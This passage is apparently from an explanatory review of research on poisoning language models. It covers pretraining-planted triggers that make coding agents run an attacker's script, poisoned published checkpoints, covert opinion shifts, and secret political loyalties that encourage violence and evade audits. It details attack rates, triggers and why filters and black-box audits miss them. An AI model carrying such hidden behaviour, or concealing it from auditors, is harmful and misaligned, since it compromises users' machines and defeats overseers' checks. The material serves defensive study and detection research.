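A coding agent takes that person out of the process. The agent is a language model connected to a program called a harness, which passes it the user's request, runs the commands it writes and returns the results so it can choose its next step. The harness often runs these commands with the user's permissions. A command can delete files, send private data to another computer or install software, so the same kind of backdoor can violate availability, confidentiality or integrity, depending on the attacker's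 command.

The model's task may be no harder to learn than before, since it only has to recognise a trigger and reproduce a short piece of text. The danger comes from the software that acts on that text. *SilentCall* had already shown that poisoned fine-tuning data can make a model misuse its tools. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several universities, tests whether someone who can only put text on the web could do something similar.

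### From poisoned web text to a working agent

The objective in the study is remote code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine. When the trigger appears, the agent writes a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The model learns only this one command, but the attacker can change the script at any time, even after the agent is in use. The backdoor therefore has narrow action breadth but very broad possible harm, because the attacker can wait until after training to decide whether to steal data or destroy it.

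The attacker can only add text to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens. They do not know the model's design, the later training data, or the format of requests to the agent. As in the earlier pretraining experiments, the planted documents are in the corpus from the start.

The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. At the highest poison rate, the attacker supplied about 100 million of those tokens, or roughly half a million documents. Every later stage used clean data. The team fine-tuned the models on general instructions, command-line tasks and examples of safe replies, then trained them on human preferences about safety, and finished with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could grade. At the 0.1% rate, they trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds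 to see how much the results varied by chance.

One of the two triggers tested was a rare string that does not occur in normal writing, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was a type of ordinary text that would come up naturally in the work of one targeted organisation. A user there could set off the backdoor with an innocent request, and the attacker would not need any access at that point. The agent also reacted to examples of this text that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% with these new examples and 92.2% with the ones it had seen, so the model had learned a general pattern.

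### Success in 32 attempts and in one

For each of about 1,000 test requests, the team sampled 32 responses and counted the request as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. If every response has the same independent chance $p$ of containing it, the chance of at least one success is

$$P_{32} = 1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

With $p = 0.08$, the chance that all 32 responses are harmless is $0.92^{32}$, or about 0.07, so the chance of at least one attack is about 93%. A reader who sees only the 32-attempt figure therefore can't tell whether the backdoor works nearly every time or about one time in twelve.

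The single-attempt rates come from the same responses. The table gives both measures after all the clean training, at a 0.1% poison rate. Each figure averages three training runs, and for the ordinary-text trigger, brackets show the lowest and highest runs.

| Model size | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
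|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model produced the command in 50.9% of its responses to the ordinary-text trigger, far more than the 8% in the example. If every request had that same chance, almost none would fail in all 32 attempts, but about 7% did, so some requests must have set off the backdoor much more reliably than others. The unevenness is greater for the rare string. If every request had a 1.8% chance per attempt, 44% would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small share of the requests. Differences between the three training runs account for part of this unevenness.

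The team defends the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, especially since a failed attempt is unlikely to expose the attacker. The agent does its job as usual, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

But the measure repeats one request 32 times, whereas real users make different requests. When successes are concentrated in certain requests, this variety makes at least one success more likely. A model with a 1.8% success rate across all requests would write the command at least once in 32 randomly chosen requests about 44% of the time. For an attacker who is targeting one particular machine and expects the trigger to appear there once, the relevant figure is 1.8%. A published success rate for an agent therefore needs to include the number of attempts it is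 based on.

All of these figures also measure how often the model writes the command, since the team did not run it. Another language model reviewed a sample of the successful responses and judged that 98.5% of the commands for the ordinary-text trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would download and run the script if pasted into a terminal. Whether a real harness would execute them depends on its permissions and on whether it asks the user first.

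### What ordinary testing would have found

The poison caused the behaviour, and the rare string activated it. Models trained without the poison never produced the attacker's command, even when the request contained a trigger. The poisoned models, once fully trained, never produced it on 300 standard command-line requests. When the team reran its test requests without the rare string, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses.

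These controls are less informative about the ordinary-text trigger. The team reports no test that removed only that text from the request, so it is unclear whether a similar request without the targeted organisation's text would also set off the backdoor. The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request, which may explain some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5%. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is a plausible step, while the rare string accompanied unrelated tasks.

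Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about as well as the clean model. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the remaining stages, they began their answers to command-line requests with the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the reference answer exactly in 11.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

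Testing the base model for the backdoor itself could also have been misleading. In the models with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 2.9% of requests after pretraining and 55.9% after clean fine-tuning, by the 32-attempt measure. The base models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning taught them that format, which let them act on what they had learned from the poisoned documents. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the success rate little. In the largest models, it was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

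Clean training that directly contradicted the attacker's behaviour had nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor, but nothing in the agent's clean training contradicted the link between this trigger and this command.

### Whether the result carries over to frontier models

The most advanced commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters. The team expects them to be at least as vulnerable, because average attack success rose with model size for both triggers and showed no sign of levelling off. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The trend is fairly convincing for the ordinary-text trigger at a 0.1% poison rate, where the attack succeeded more often on each of the three largest models than on any of the middle-sized ones.

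The trend with model size is much less convincing at lower poison rates. In a further set of single trials, the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If size were the main influence, the largest model should have had the highest rate. The middle model's rate was also higher than in any of the three runs at that size in the main experiment (the best reached 9.4%), although those runs contained about ten times as many poisoned documents. With only one run per condition, some of this variation is surely noise, but it makes any extrapolation from three sizes look unreliable.

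The agent backdoor also takes more poison to plant. The 250 documents that were enough for gibberish at every model size failed to plant it in any trial. With 2,500 documents, a single 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in 0.07% of its responses to requests containing the rare string. When each request was tried 32 times, 1.4% of requests produced the command at least once. With the ordinary-text trigger, 2,500 documents had no lasting effect in the two smaller models, and the team did not try that number in the largest. The abstract's statement that the attack still works at a poison rate of 0.0005% is correct, but it refers to the very weak result with the rare string.

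The 92.7% figure required about half a million documents. Graf and colleagues estimated how many pages an attacker would have to try in order to plant 250 documents through web comments. Scaled up in proportion, their estimate implies between 200 million and two billion pages for half a million documents. An attacker with their own websites might do better, but that is still a lot of text to add unnoticed. The same documents would make up 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and no experiment has tested whether they would still work in a corpus that large.

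Commercial training also differs from the study's in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender. Many developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality data, which the study did not include. Its reinforcement learning used 200 single-step tasks, whereas commercial agents learn to work through long sequences of steps. A more capable agent might remember the planted link better, as the team suggests, or it might recognise that downloading and running an unfamiliar script is a bad idea. The experiments give good reason to reject the assumption that clean post-training will remove such a backdoor, but they do not establish that frontier models are at least as vulnerable as the models tested.

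The study also tested only a fixed command, not whether planted text could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the machine it is running on or to write subtle security flaws suited to each program it edits. Such flaws would be harder to catch than an unexplained download, and it is still unknown whether pretraining data can durably plant that behaviour.

### Attacks through shared datasets and model files

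Attackers can also enter the pipeline later. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three ways to attack an agent's training: supplying poisoned data, supplying a model that already contains a backdoor, and corrupting the environment where the developer collects examples of the agent at work. The third requires no direct access to the training pipeline.

In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers described in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution and other malicious activity by coding agents. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study from the same month. It measured what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning an open model on poisoned data and publishing the result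 for others to download.

This attacker has far more power over training than someone who plants text on the web. They choose the data and the training method, and can test the backdoor before releasing the model. The main experiments used a quarter or half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, a ratio no outsider could reach in a pretraining corpus. But the attacker has to persuade people to download the model, and once it is public they cannot choose who uses it or which harness it runs in.

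The team tested three harmful commands, one for each of the traditional security categories. One deleted the user's working files (availability), another sent a record of the user's commands to the attacker (confidentiality), and the third gave the attacker remote access to the machine (integrity). An attack counted as successful only if the harness ran the command and the command had its intended effect, which is a stricter definition than the one in the pretraining study.

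The team then placed the trigger in five public software projects that the models had not seen in training. At the higher poison rate, average success across the three commands and two model sizes ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%. At the lower rate, it ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%, even though success on tasks like those in the training data was above 85%, so a test that used only familiar tasks would have greatly overstated how well the backdoor worked elsewhere. Without the trigger, the models never ran the harmful command in 11 of the 12 conditions and ran it in 5% of trials in the other.

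Syros and colleagues found no consistent advantage for their 9-billion-parameter model over their 4-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning a finished model differs from poisoning its pretraining, so this result doesn't contradict the trend in the pretraining study, but it is another reason not to assume that larger models are generally more vulnerable.

Further reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks did not remove the backdoor. The success rate for the data-stealing command went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. The finished smaller model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, compared with 31.0% for the original, and 40.9% on another, compared with 42.9%. A user who compared those scores might well have preferred the poisoned version. The larger poisoned model fell further behind its original on the second benchmark, scoring 47.3% against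 54.3%, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

The backdoor also worked in harnesses the attacker had not used in training, though less reliably. In the smaller model, its success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, the harness that produced the training examples. The rate fell to 74.0% in the open-source harness Pi and to 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex.

### Defences for each kind of access

To defend against planted web text, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends controlling the sources of pretraining data, for instance by preferring trusted ones and giving anonymous text less weight. The team doubts that filters alone would be enough, because the poisoned documents can read like ordinary prose. This advice doesn't help users of a model that somebody else has already trained. They usually have no access to the training data, and Syros and colleagues point out that there is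 no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign checkpoints and verify where they came from at each stage, so that an intruder cannot replace a model's weights unnoticed. This works when the publisher is honest, but it offers little protection in the *Kerkoporta* scenario, where the attacker is the publisher and can put a valid signature on a poisoned model.

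An attacker who has the model file does not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the network's small computing units. It also reports that frontier agents could identify the abnormal edits. This is encouraging for files that should match a trusted original. But fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, so for a fine-tuned model, changed weights alone are not evidence of an attack, and an inspector would have to work out which changes were malicious.

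Checking the agent's commands before they run helps against all of these attacks, because the harmful command has to reach the harness however the backdoor got into the model. The pretraining team considers this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Its suggestions include running the agent in an isolated environment, giving it only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for risky operations, and screening commands with a classifier. The check has to cover the commands themselves, because a user who looks only at the completed task might see nothing wrong. In two of the three *Kerkoporta* attacks, the agent ran the harmful command alongside its normal work and could still finish the job.

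## Changing a model's opinions of a person, country or brand

A tester can search an agent's output for an attacker's command, but can't detect a changed opinion this way. If a model names the United Kingdom as its favourite country, the answer isn't wrong, and an untampered model might give it too. The sign of an attack is that the poisoned model favours the country more often than it would have without the poisoning. A study of this objective therefore needs a clean model for comparison, a set of questions, and a rule for deciding which answers count as favourable.

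An unpoisoned model's score can be far from zero. When Graf and colleagues asked unpoisoned models to choose between two rival companies, the models picked the attacker's favourite 51 to 57% of the time, as expected with only two options. The smallest fine-tuned model's score of 64% was therefore a shift of about 7 points, but without the unpoisoned score a reader might think the attack had mostly worked.

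The scoring rule has to distinguish a changed opinion of the target from a general change in sentiment. In its attack on a famous person, *ToxScreen* doesn't count answers that don't discuss that person. The highest success rate for each of its six models ranged from 55 to 100%. It was 92% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100% for the 70-billion one, the two models in which the benchmark's general sentiment backdoor had failed. The rate was 0 to 3% on prompts about other subjects, but this is weak evidence that the attack affects only opinions of the target, because answers to those prompts rarely mention the person and so rarely count. A clean model's answers about the same person are a better baseline.

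### Phantom Transfer

The main study of covertly changing a model's opinions is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, first released February 2026), from a group connected with LASR Labs, a London research programme on AI risk. It considers a developer who fine-tunes a model on instructions with short responses, intending only to make it more concise. An attacker has tampered with the responses so that the model also comes to favour a chosen target, without openly praising it.

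The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The team trained four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2) on poisoned data from two different sources, which makes 32 combinations. For each one, they also trained a model on clean data with the same apparent purpose. They then asked every model 50 versions of a question such as "name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. If $s$ is that proportion, the effect of the attack is

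$$\Delta = s_{\text{poisoned}} - s_{\text{clean}}$$

The clean model in this comparison should have gone through the same training apart from the poison, because harmless fine-tuning can also change answers. In a side experiment, a Llama model was trained on poisoned data to make it claim to be smarter than people and other models. The original model never claimed this, but it did so 10% of the time after clean training and 100% of the time after poisoned training. The poison therefore accounts for 90 percentage points of the increase, and the ordinary training for the other 10.

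The table averages the scores of the four models for each target and data source.

| Target | Poisoned data from Gemma-3 | Poisoned data from GPT-4.1 | Highest score of any clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Catholicism | 63% | 42% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Joseph Stalin | 25% | 1% | 0% |

The paper reports an average of 51% across all 32 poisoned models, but its results for the individual models average 44%. The 51% matches the average for the 16 models trained on data from Gemma-3. Both numbers are far above the clean models' average of about 0.25%, so the poison almost certainly changed the answers.

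Two further counts help show what kind of change the training caused. The first also includes answers closely related to the target, such as Christianity for Catholicism. This count was usually higher for Catholicism and Stalin, so the training had often shifted the models toward related answers as well. The second counts how often the model names the target as its least favourite country, religion or leader, to check whether the training had simply made the target's name come up more often.

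The second check mattered for Stalin, because counting mentions alone might have made a failed attack look successful. The data from GPT-4.1 did not make any model favour him. The team suggests this may be because GPT-4.1 is too well aligned to produce effective material of this kind. After training on that data, GPT-4.1 Mini never named Stalin as its favourite leader and named him as its least favourite 61% of the time, compared with 9% after clean training.

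With 50 questions, individual scores are rough. If the answers are independent and the true rate is 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points. The published results contain an accidental illustration. The broader count accepts every answer that the narrower one does, so it can't be lower on the same set of answers, yet for one model the narrower count was 60% and the broader one 44%. The team evidently scored them on separate answers, and the gap gives some idea of how much a score can move between one sample and the next.

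### Where the attack was weak

The attack's strength in three additional models was not predictable from the first four. The score for Reagan was 6% in Gemma-4, 74% in Llama-3.1 and 96% in Qwen3. For Catholicism, Qwen3 scored 12%, while the other two scored about 40%.

The team also tested 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Gemma-3. Mentions of the target rose by at least 10 percentage points for 6 of the 30 in each of the two smaller models, and for 11 in the largest. Marie Curie gained between 38 and 58 points across the models. Pablo Picasso, Angela Merkel, George Orwell, Michael Jackson and Al Capone gained nothing in any of the three models.

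Some of those zeros may be measurement failures. The questions asked for the greatest or most admirable person in various fields, so they could detect a change only when the target reached first place. A model's opinion of Picasso could improve considerably and it would still name Leonardo da Vinci every time. Few of the questions people ask models are like these. A five-word answer about a model's favourite president doesn't show whether its advice on planning a holiday or writing an essay about the 1980s has become slanted.

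The team also built a triggered version that favours Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. In all four models, mentions of Catholicism rose most when the prompt named Reagan, less when it referred to the United States, and least when it covered unrelated topics. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favoured subject worked much less well.

The poisoned models also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, though the main discussion of the attack passes over this. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after clean training but an average of 29% after training on the poisoned data from Gemma-3. Gemma-3 itself fell from 43% to about 17%. Models trained on the poisoned data from GPT-4.1 lost less than 10 points on average. A developer who ran this test before release would have had good reason to investigate several of these models, even without suspecting that anyone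 had tampered with their opinions.

### Filtering, paraphrasing and auditing

The defences in the study tried to clean the data before training. One filter removed examples with unusually frequent words, and another had a language model review each example. Each filter also had an informed version with advantages no real defender would have. The informed language model knew the target and had a description of the attack, and the informed word filter could compare the suspect data with a clean copy. A third defence used a language model to paraphrase every response. The table gives average scores over 16 models for each treatment, all trained on the data from Gemma-3.

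| Treatment of the data | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% of examples | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter, ordinary | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter, informed | 53% |
| Language-model filter, ordinary | 53% |
| Language-model filter, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every response | 36% |

Removing a random tenth of the data should have made almost no difference, but the score was 5 points higher afterwards. Differences of that size are probably noise, so there is no convincing evidence that any of the filters helped. Paraphrasing helped, cutting the score by more than a quarter, but much of the attack's effect remained.

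The language-model filter caught every poisoned example in three older attacks, but no filter flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, about the same share as it flagged by mistake in clean data. Five further methods did little better on GPT-4.1 Mini. The one that gave the defender the biggest advantage, a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, stopped the attack for Stalin but left scores of 34 to 56% for the other three targets.

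These defences all remove or rewrite individual examples, though some first search the whole dataset for clues. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked instead for a trace of the bias in the average of all the responses. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean responses to the same prompts, and averaged the differences. They then listed the 20 topics closest to the result and checked whether any was related to the bias. If the defender had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, the list included a related topic for 97% of the biases present, with a 7% false alarm rate. Without that model, the figures were 57% and 11%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the method scored 0.83 with the clean model and 0.46 without it.

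This is the first good evidence that the attack can be detected from the data, but the method isn't a working defence. It often finds only a broad category, such as religion, and it can't tell whether the data favours or opposes the topic. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every response was poisoned in favour of a single target. A developer would also have to decide what to do with a dataset that seemed to lean towards religion.

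An audit examines the model after training. Draganov and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another and a third judges the conversation. Models with the pro-Reagan bias scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, while an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. Asking the models directly about their favourite things and loyalties worked better. A judge flagged every such test of the poisoned models as suspicious, compared with 30% of tests of the unpoisoned one.

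The judge seldom identified the problem, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the tests of GPT-4.1 and 30% of those of Gemma-3, and never for the other two models. With the triggered version, direct questions raised suspicion in 80% of tests of Gemma-3 but in at most 20% for the other models. No explanation in those tests mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

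### Share or number of poisoned examples

In most of these experiments, the attacker supplied every response in the dataset. To test the effect of adding clean data, the team trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of clean examples and poisoned ones targeting Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so doubling the number of poisoned examples without raising their share made little difference. If the same share were needed in the full dataset of 52,000 examples, matching that result would take about 20,800 poisoned ones.

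This appears to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough regardless of the amount of clean data. However, every attack they tested had a trigger, and a reader's comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the team's post about the work, suggests why that might matter. Ordinary training data almost never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. An opinion that is always active affects the model's responses to ordinary prompts, so each clean example pulls those responses back towards normal. The attacker therefore needs more poisoned data to offset a larger amount of clean data.

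The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier result that clean training removes a backdoor quickly when the clean data directly contradicts the attacker's behaviour, but it remains a hypothesis. A direct test would separately vary the number and share of poisoned examples for the triggered version of Phantom Transfer, which the team trained only on half-poisoned data. The evidence that share matters is also limited, since it comes from one target and one model.

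It also doesn't show that opinions in general depend on the poison's share of the training data. In the pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues, where the planted text openly preferred one company, cutting the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.001% reduced the shift in the largest base model only from 19 points to 11.2. At the lower rate, the smallest model shifted by only 3.0 points. If share were all that mattered, the two models should have shifted by similar amounts, but the largest trained on 20 times as much text and so on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. Larger models may just learn such preferences more easily, so this isn't a clean test either. Still, ordinary web text seldom compares Renault with Citroën, and it may counteract an opinion on such a narrow subject almost as little as it counteracts a trigger.

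### An attack inside an ordinary training run

The idea of hiding the attack inside useful training comes from *Insider Training*, a 2025 study by the same four researchers. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues argue that a training run must accomplish something besides the attack, because otherwise no developer would carry it out. Their training run had to make the model favour either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the birds), while also making it concise, preserving its general abilities and escaping notice.

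This constraint makes the test harder for both sides. The attacker has to change the model's opinion without spoiling the improvement the developer wanted. The developer expects the model to change, so can't treat every difference from the original as suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* used the same constraint, and its poisoned GPT-4.1 gave answers about as short as the clean version's, with an average of 33 characters for the poisoned model and 32 for the clean one.

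The attacker in the 2025 study is an insider, either an employee or an AI system that the developer uses to write data or grade responses. The study tested poisoned fine-tuning data and, separately, reinforcement learning in which a corrupted grader rewarded favourable mentions of the target. It scored Gemma-3 on the favourite-thing question and on a choice between the target and an alternative. The original model never named either target on the favourite-thing question, and it picked the target about 20% of the time when given the choice. An attack succeeded if the model named the target more than 20% of the time or chose it over the alternative more than 40% of the time.

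Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the direct-comparison score above 40% for the United Kingdom and for turkeys. The favourite-thing score rose only for the United Kingdom with fine-tuning and for turkeys with reinforcement learning, so a study that used only the favourite-thing question would have reported the other two cases as failures. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the public figures in *Phantom Transfer* gained more favour than their scores of zero suggest.

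The fine-tuning attack succeeded only when at least 75% of the data was poisoned, while the reinforcement learning attack succeeded at 25%. An outsider is unlikely to control three quarters of a developer's fine-tuning data, which is one reason the study assumes an insider. The attacks also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 10 to 15 percentage points, so they did not fully meet the study's condition that the model keep its general abilities. A developer might have attributed the drop to the training for brevity, but might also have investigated it.

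The researchers tried three filters on the data, and none was consistently best. One that looked for examples with unusual meanings caught 68% of the poisoned prompts about turkeys in the reinforcement learning data, but only 6% of those the researchers had written about the United Kingdom. The filters made no visible difference to the fine-tuning attacks. For reinforcement learning, the model's preference for the United Kingdom fell after filtering, but it fell about as much when the researchers removed a random 10% of the data, so they couldn't rule out chance.

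The filters could also flag unfamiliar clean data as poison. The researchers set the word-frequency filter for a 10% false-positive rate, but it flagged 77.6% of a harmless dataset that developers use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

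## Models that depart from their developer's intentions: hidden loyalty and open sabotage

An attack that makes a model name the United Kingdom as its favourite country changes the model's stated opinion, but may never affect its actions. A more ambitious attacker would want the model to work for or against somebody while appearing to do its ordinary job.

Hidden loyalty and open sabotage are both forms of behavioural divergence, the working label for a model's departure from its developer's intended conduct. A model may diverge all the time or only in certain circumstances, and it may or may not conceal this. Divergence can also arise without an attack, because training often produces conduct that nobody planned. Identifying divergence requires knowing what the developer intended, which developers do not always publish.

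The backdoored model in the hiking boots example praises one brand when a conversation turns to mountain walking. A model loyal to the manufacturer might do that too, but it might also leave a competitor out of a comparison, or advise a civil servant against stricter rules on waterproofing chemicals. The attacker would have chosen the company to benefit but none of these specific actions in advance.

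This makes testing harder. Someone who suspects a fixed backdoor can enter the suspected trigger and look for the expected output. With a disposition there is no expected output, so the tester has to judge whether an answer helps the principal and whether a clean model would have given it anyway. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger build this comparison into their definition. If $F$ is an output that favours the principal and $c$ is the circumstance that activates the loyalty, then

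$$P_{\text{trained}}(F \mid c) > P_{\text{clean}}(F \mid c)$$

and the two probabilities are about equal when $c$ is absent. The behaviour must also be harmful, and the model must not reveal it.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour a particular politician, whom they do not name. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards political violence. In other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty is narrow on both breadth scales, although the model writes its own encouragement rather than repeating a fixed text.

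The behaviour appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% when the politician was the correct one but the user showed no extreme intent, and in at most 1% when the user supported a different politician.

The researchers also gave the 7-billion-parameter model a conventional backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed sentence. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the loyalty being more complex. That is probably right, but the two training sets also differed in other ways, so the 60 to 1 ratio is not a general measure of how much harder a loyalty is to plant.

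### Five levels of auditor knowledge

Lamerton and Roger audited the models as an outsider would, by giving them text and reading their responses, and varied how much the auditor knew beforehand. At each level of knowledge, they collected 150 responses per model using five fixed techniques, such as questioning the model directly, writing the first words of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They also ran Petri, the automated interrogator used on the Phantom Transfer models, 20 times per model at each level.

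| Level | What the auditor knows | Fixed techniques: loyalty detected (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% | Little different from clean models |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% | Little different from clean models |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0%, 0%, 0% | Little different from clean models |
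| 4 | Level 2, plus who the politician is | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% | Little different from clean models |
| 5 | Everything | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% | Harmful behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, but clean models showed it too |

Seeing no revelations in 150 responses does not rule out a low rate. If a model revealed its loyalty in 2% of responses, the chance of seeing no revelation in 150 independent responses would be $0.98^{150}$, or about 5%. These responses were not fully independent, because they included three samples from each prompt. Still, an auditor would need to read many responses to find the loyalty at that rate.

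At the third level, the auditor knows exactly which circumstances bring out the behaviour but still finds nothing. The selectivity figures mostly explain why, since the loyalty needs both the right politician and the right kind of user and almost never appears with only one of them. An auditor who can imitate the user but has to guess the politician will usually guess wrong. Knowing the politician without the circumstances helped a little more, mostly because some models then revealed the loyalty under direct questioning, which succeeded between 10 and 17% of the time at level 4. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the experiment, states that direct interrogation never succeeded, but this is true only of the first three levels.

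The success rule was also strict. A response to one of the fixed techniques counted as a detection only if it revealed the right politician, the right activating circumstances and the encouragement of extreme acts. A model that confessed loyalty to the right politician but gave the wrong circumstances counted as undetected, although a real auditor would surely have looked further. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models under pressure often claim hidden objectives they do not have. Even with detailed instructions to ignore such false claims, the language model judge flagged 106 responses, of which the researchers confirmed only 71 by hand.

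They ran the same audits on the three original Qwen models. The fixed techniques detected no loyalty in them at any level, so the small percentages at levels 4 and 5 do reflect the training. Petri's results are harder to interpret at level 5, where the auditor played an angry supporter of the politician and checked whether the model would give dangerous help. The smallest original model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of these conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal model of the same size. A small model with weak safety training can therefore give such answers without any loyalty, and anyone who had tested only the loyal model would have mistaken the 40% for a successful detection.

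Comparing politicians is more informative, since a merely careless model should help them all equally. When the researchers used the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, they detected the loyalty in 18% of responses about the favoured politician and 4 to 8% of those about four others. At level 4, a similar comparison using Petri showed no meaningful difference because the behaviour appeared too rarely.

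### Finding the loyalty in the training data

Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned, keeping the number of poisoned examples roughly constant and varying the amount of clean conversation. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the test conversations designed to activate it, which fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share.

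For each dataset, a language model read 100 randomly chosen conversations and rated each from 1 to 5 on how concerning it would be as training data. The model's instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

| Poison rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Of these, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned fell from 71% to 60% and then 33%. A random hundred would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, and the inspector gave the top rating to roughly a third to a half of them each time, so it did not obviously get worse at recognising poison. It also gave the top rating to two clean conversations each time, and these made up a larger share of the top-rated conversations as poison became rarer.

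Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest rate, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That holds for a dataset in which a person can read everything the inspector flags. For an inspector that catches a share $r$ of the poison and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless data, the proportion of its alarms that are real at poison rate $\pi$ is

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

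Suppose a detector flags 40% of poisoned conversations ($r = 0.4$) and 2% of clean ones ($f = 0.02$), roughly the rates in this experiment. In a dataset of a million conversations, 0.1% of them poisoned, it would raise about 400 real alarms and 20,000 false ones, so only 2% of the alarms would be real. This estimate is based on a few flagged conversations, and the true percentage could be several times higher or lower, but most alarms would still be false.

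The poisoned conversations were also easy for the inspector to detect because they openly encouraged extreme acts. The Phantom Transfer data had no such content, and filters detected little of it. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data might evade this kind of inspection. Their result supports checking training data for conversations that no developer would want a model to imitate.

The models trained on diluted data were also harder to catch by questioning. In 300 Petri conversations across the three models and five levels, the loyal behaviour appeared three times, always when the auditor knew everything. This may not reflect good concealment, because the loyalty seldom appeared in conversations unlike those the researchers had used to train and test it. It might have been equally unreliable with real users.

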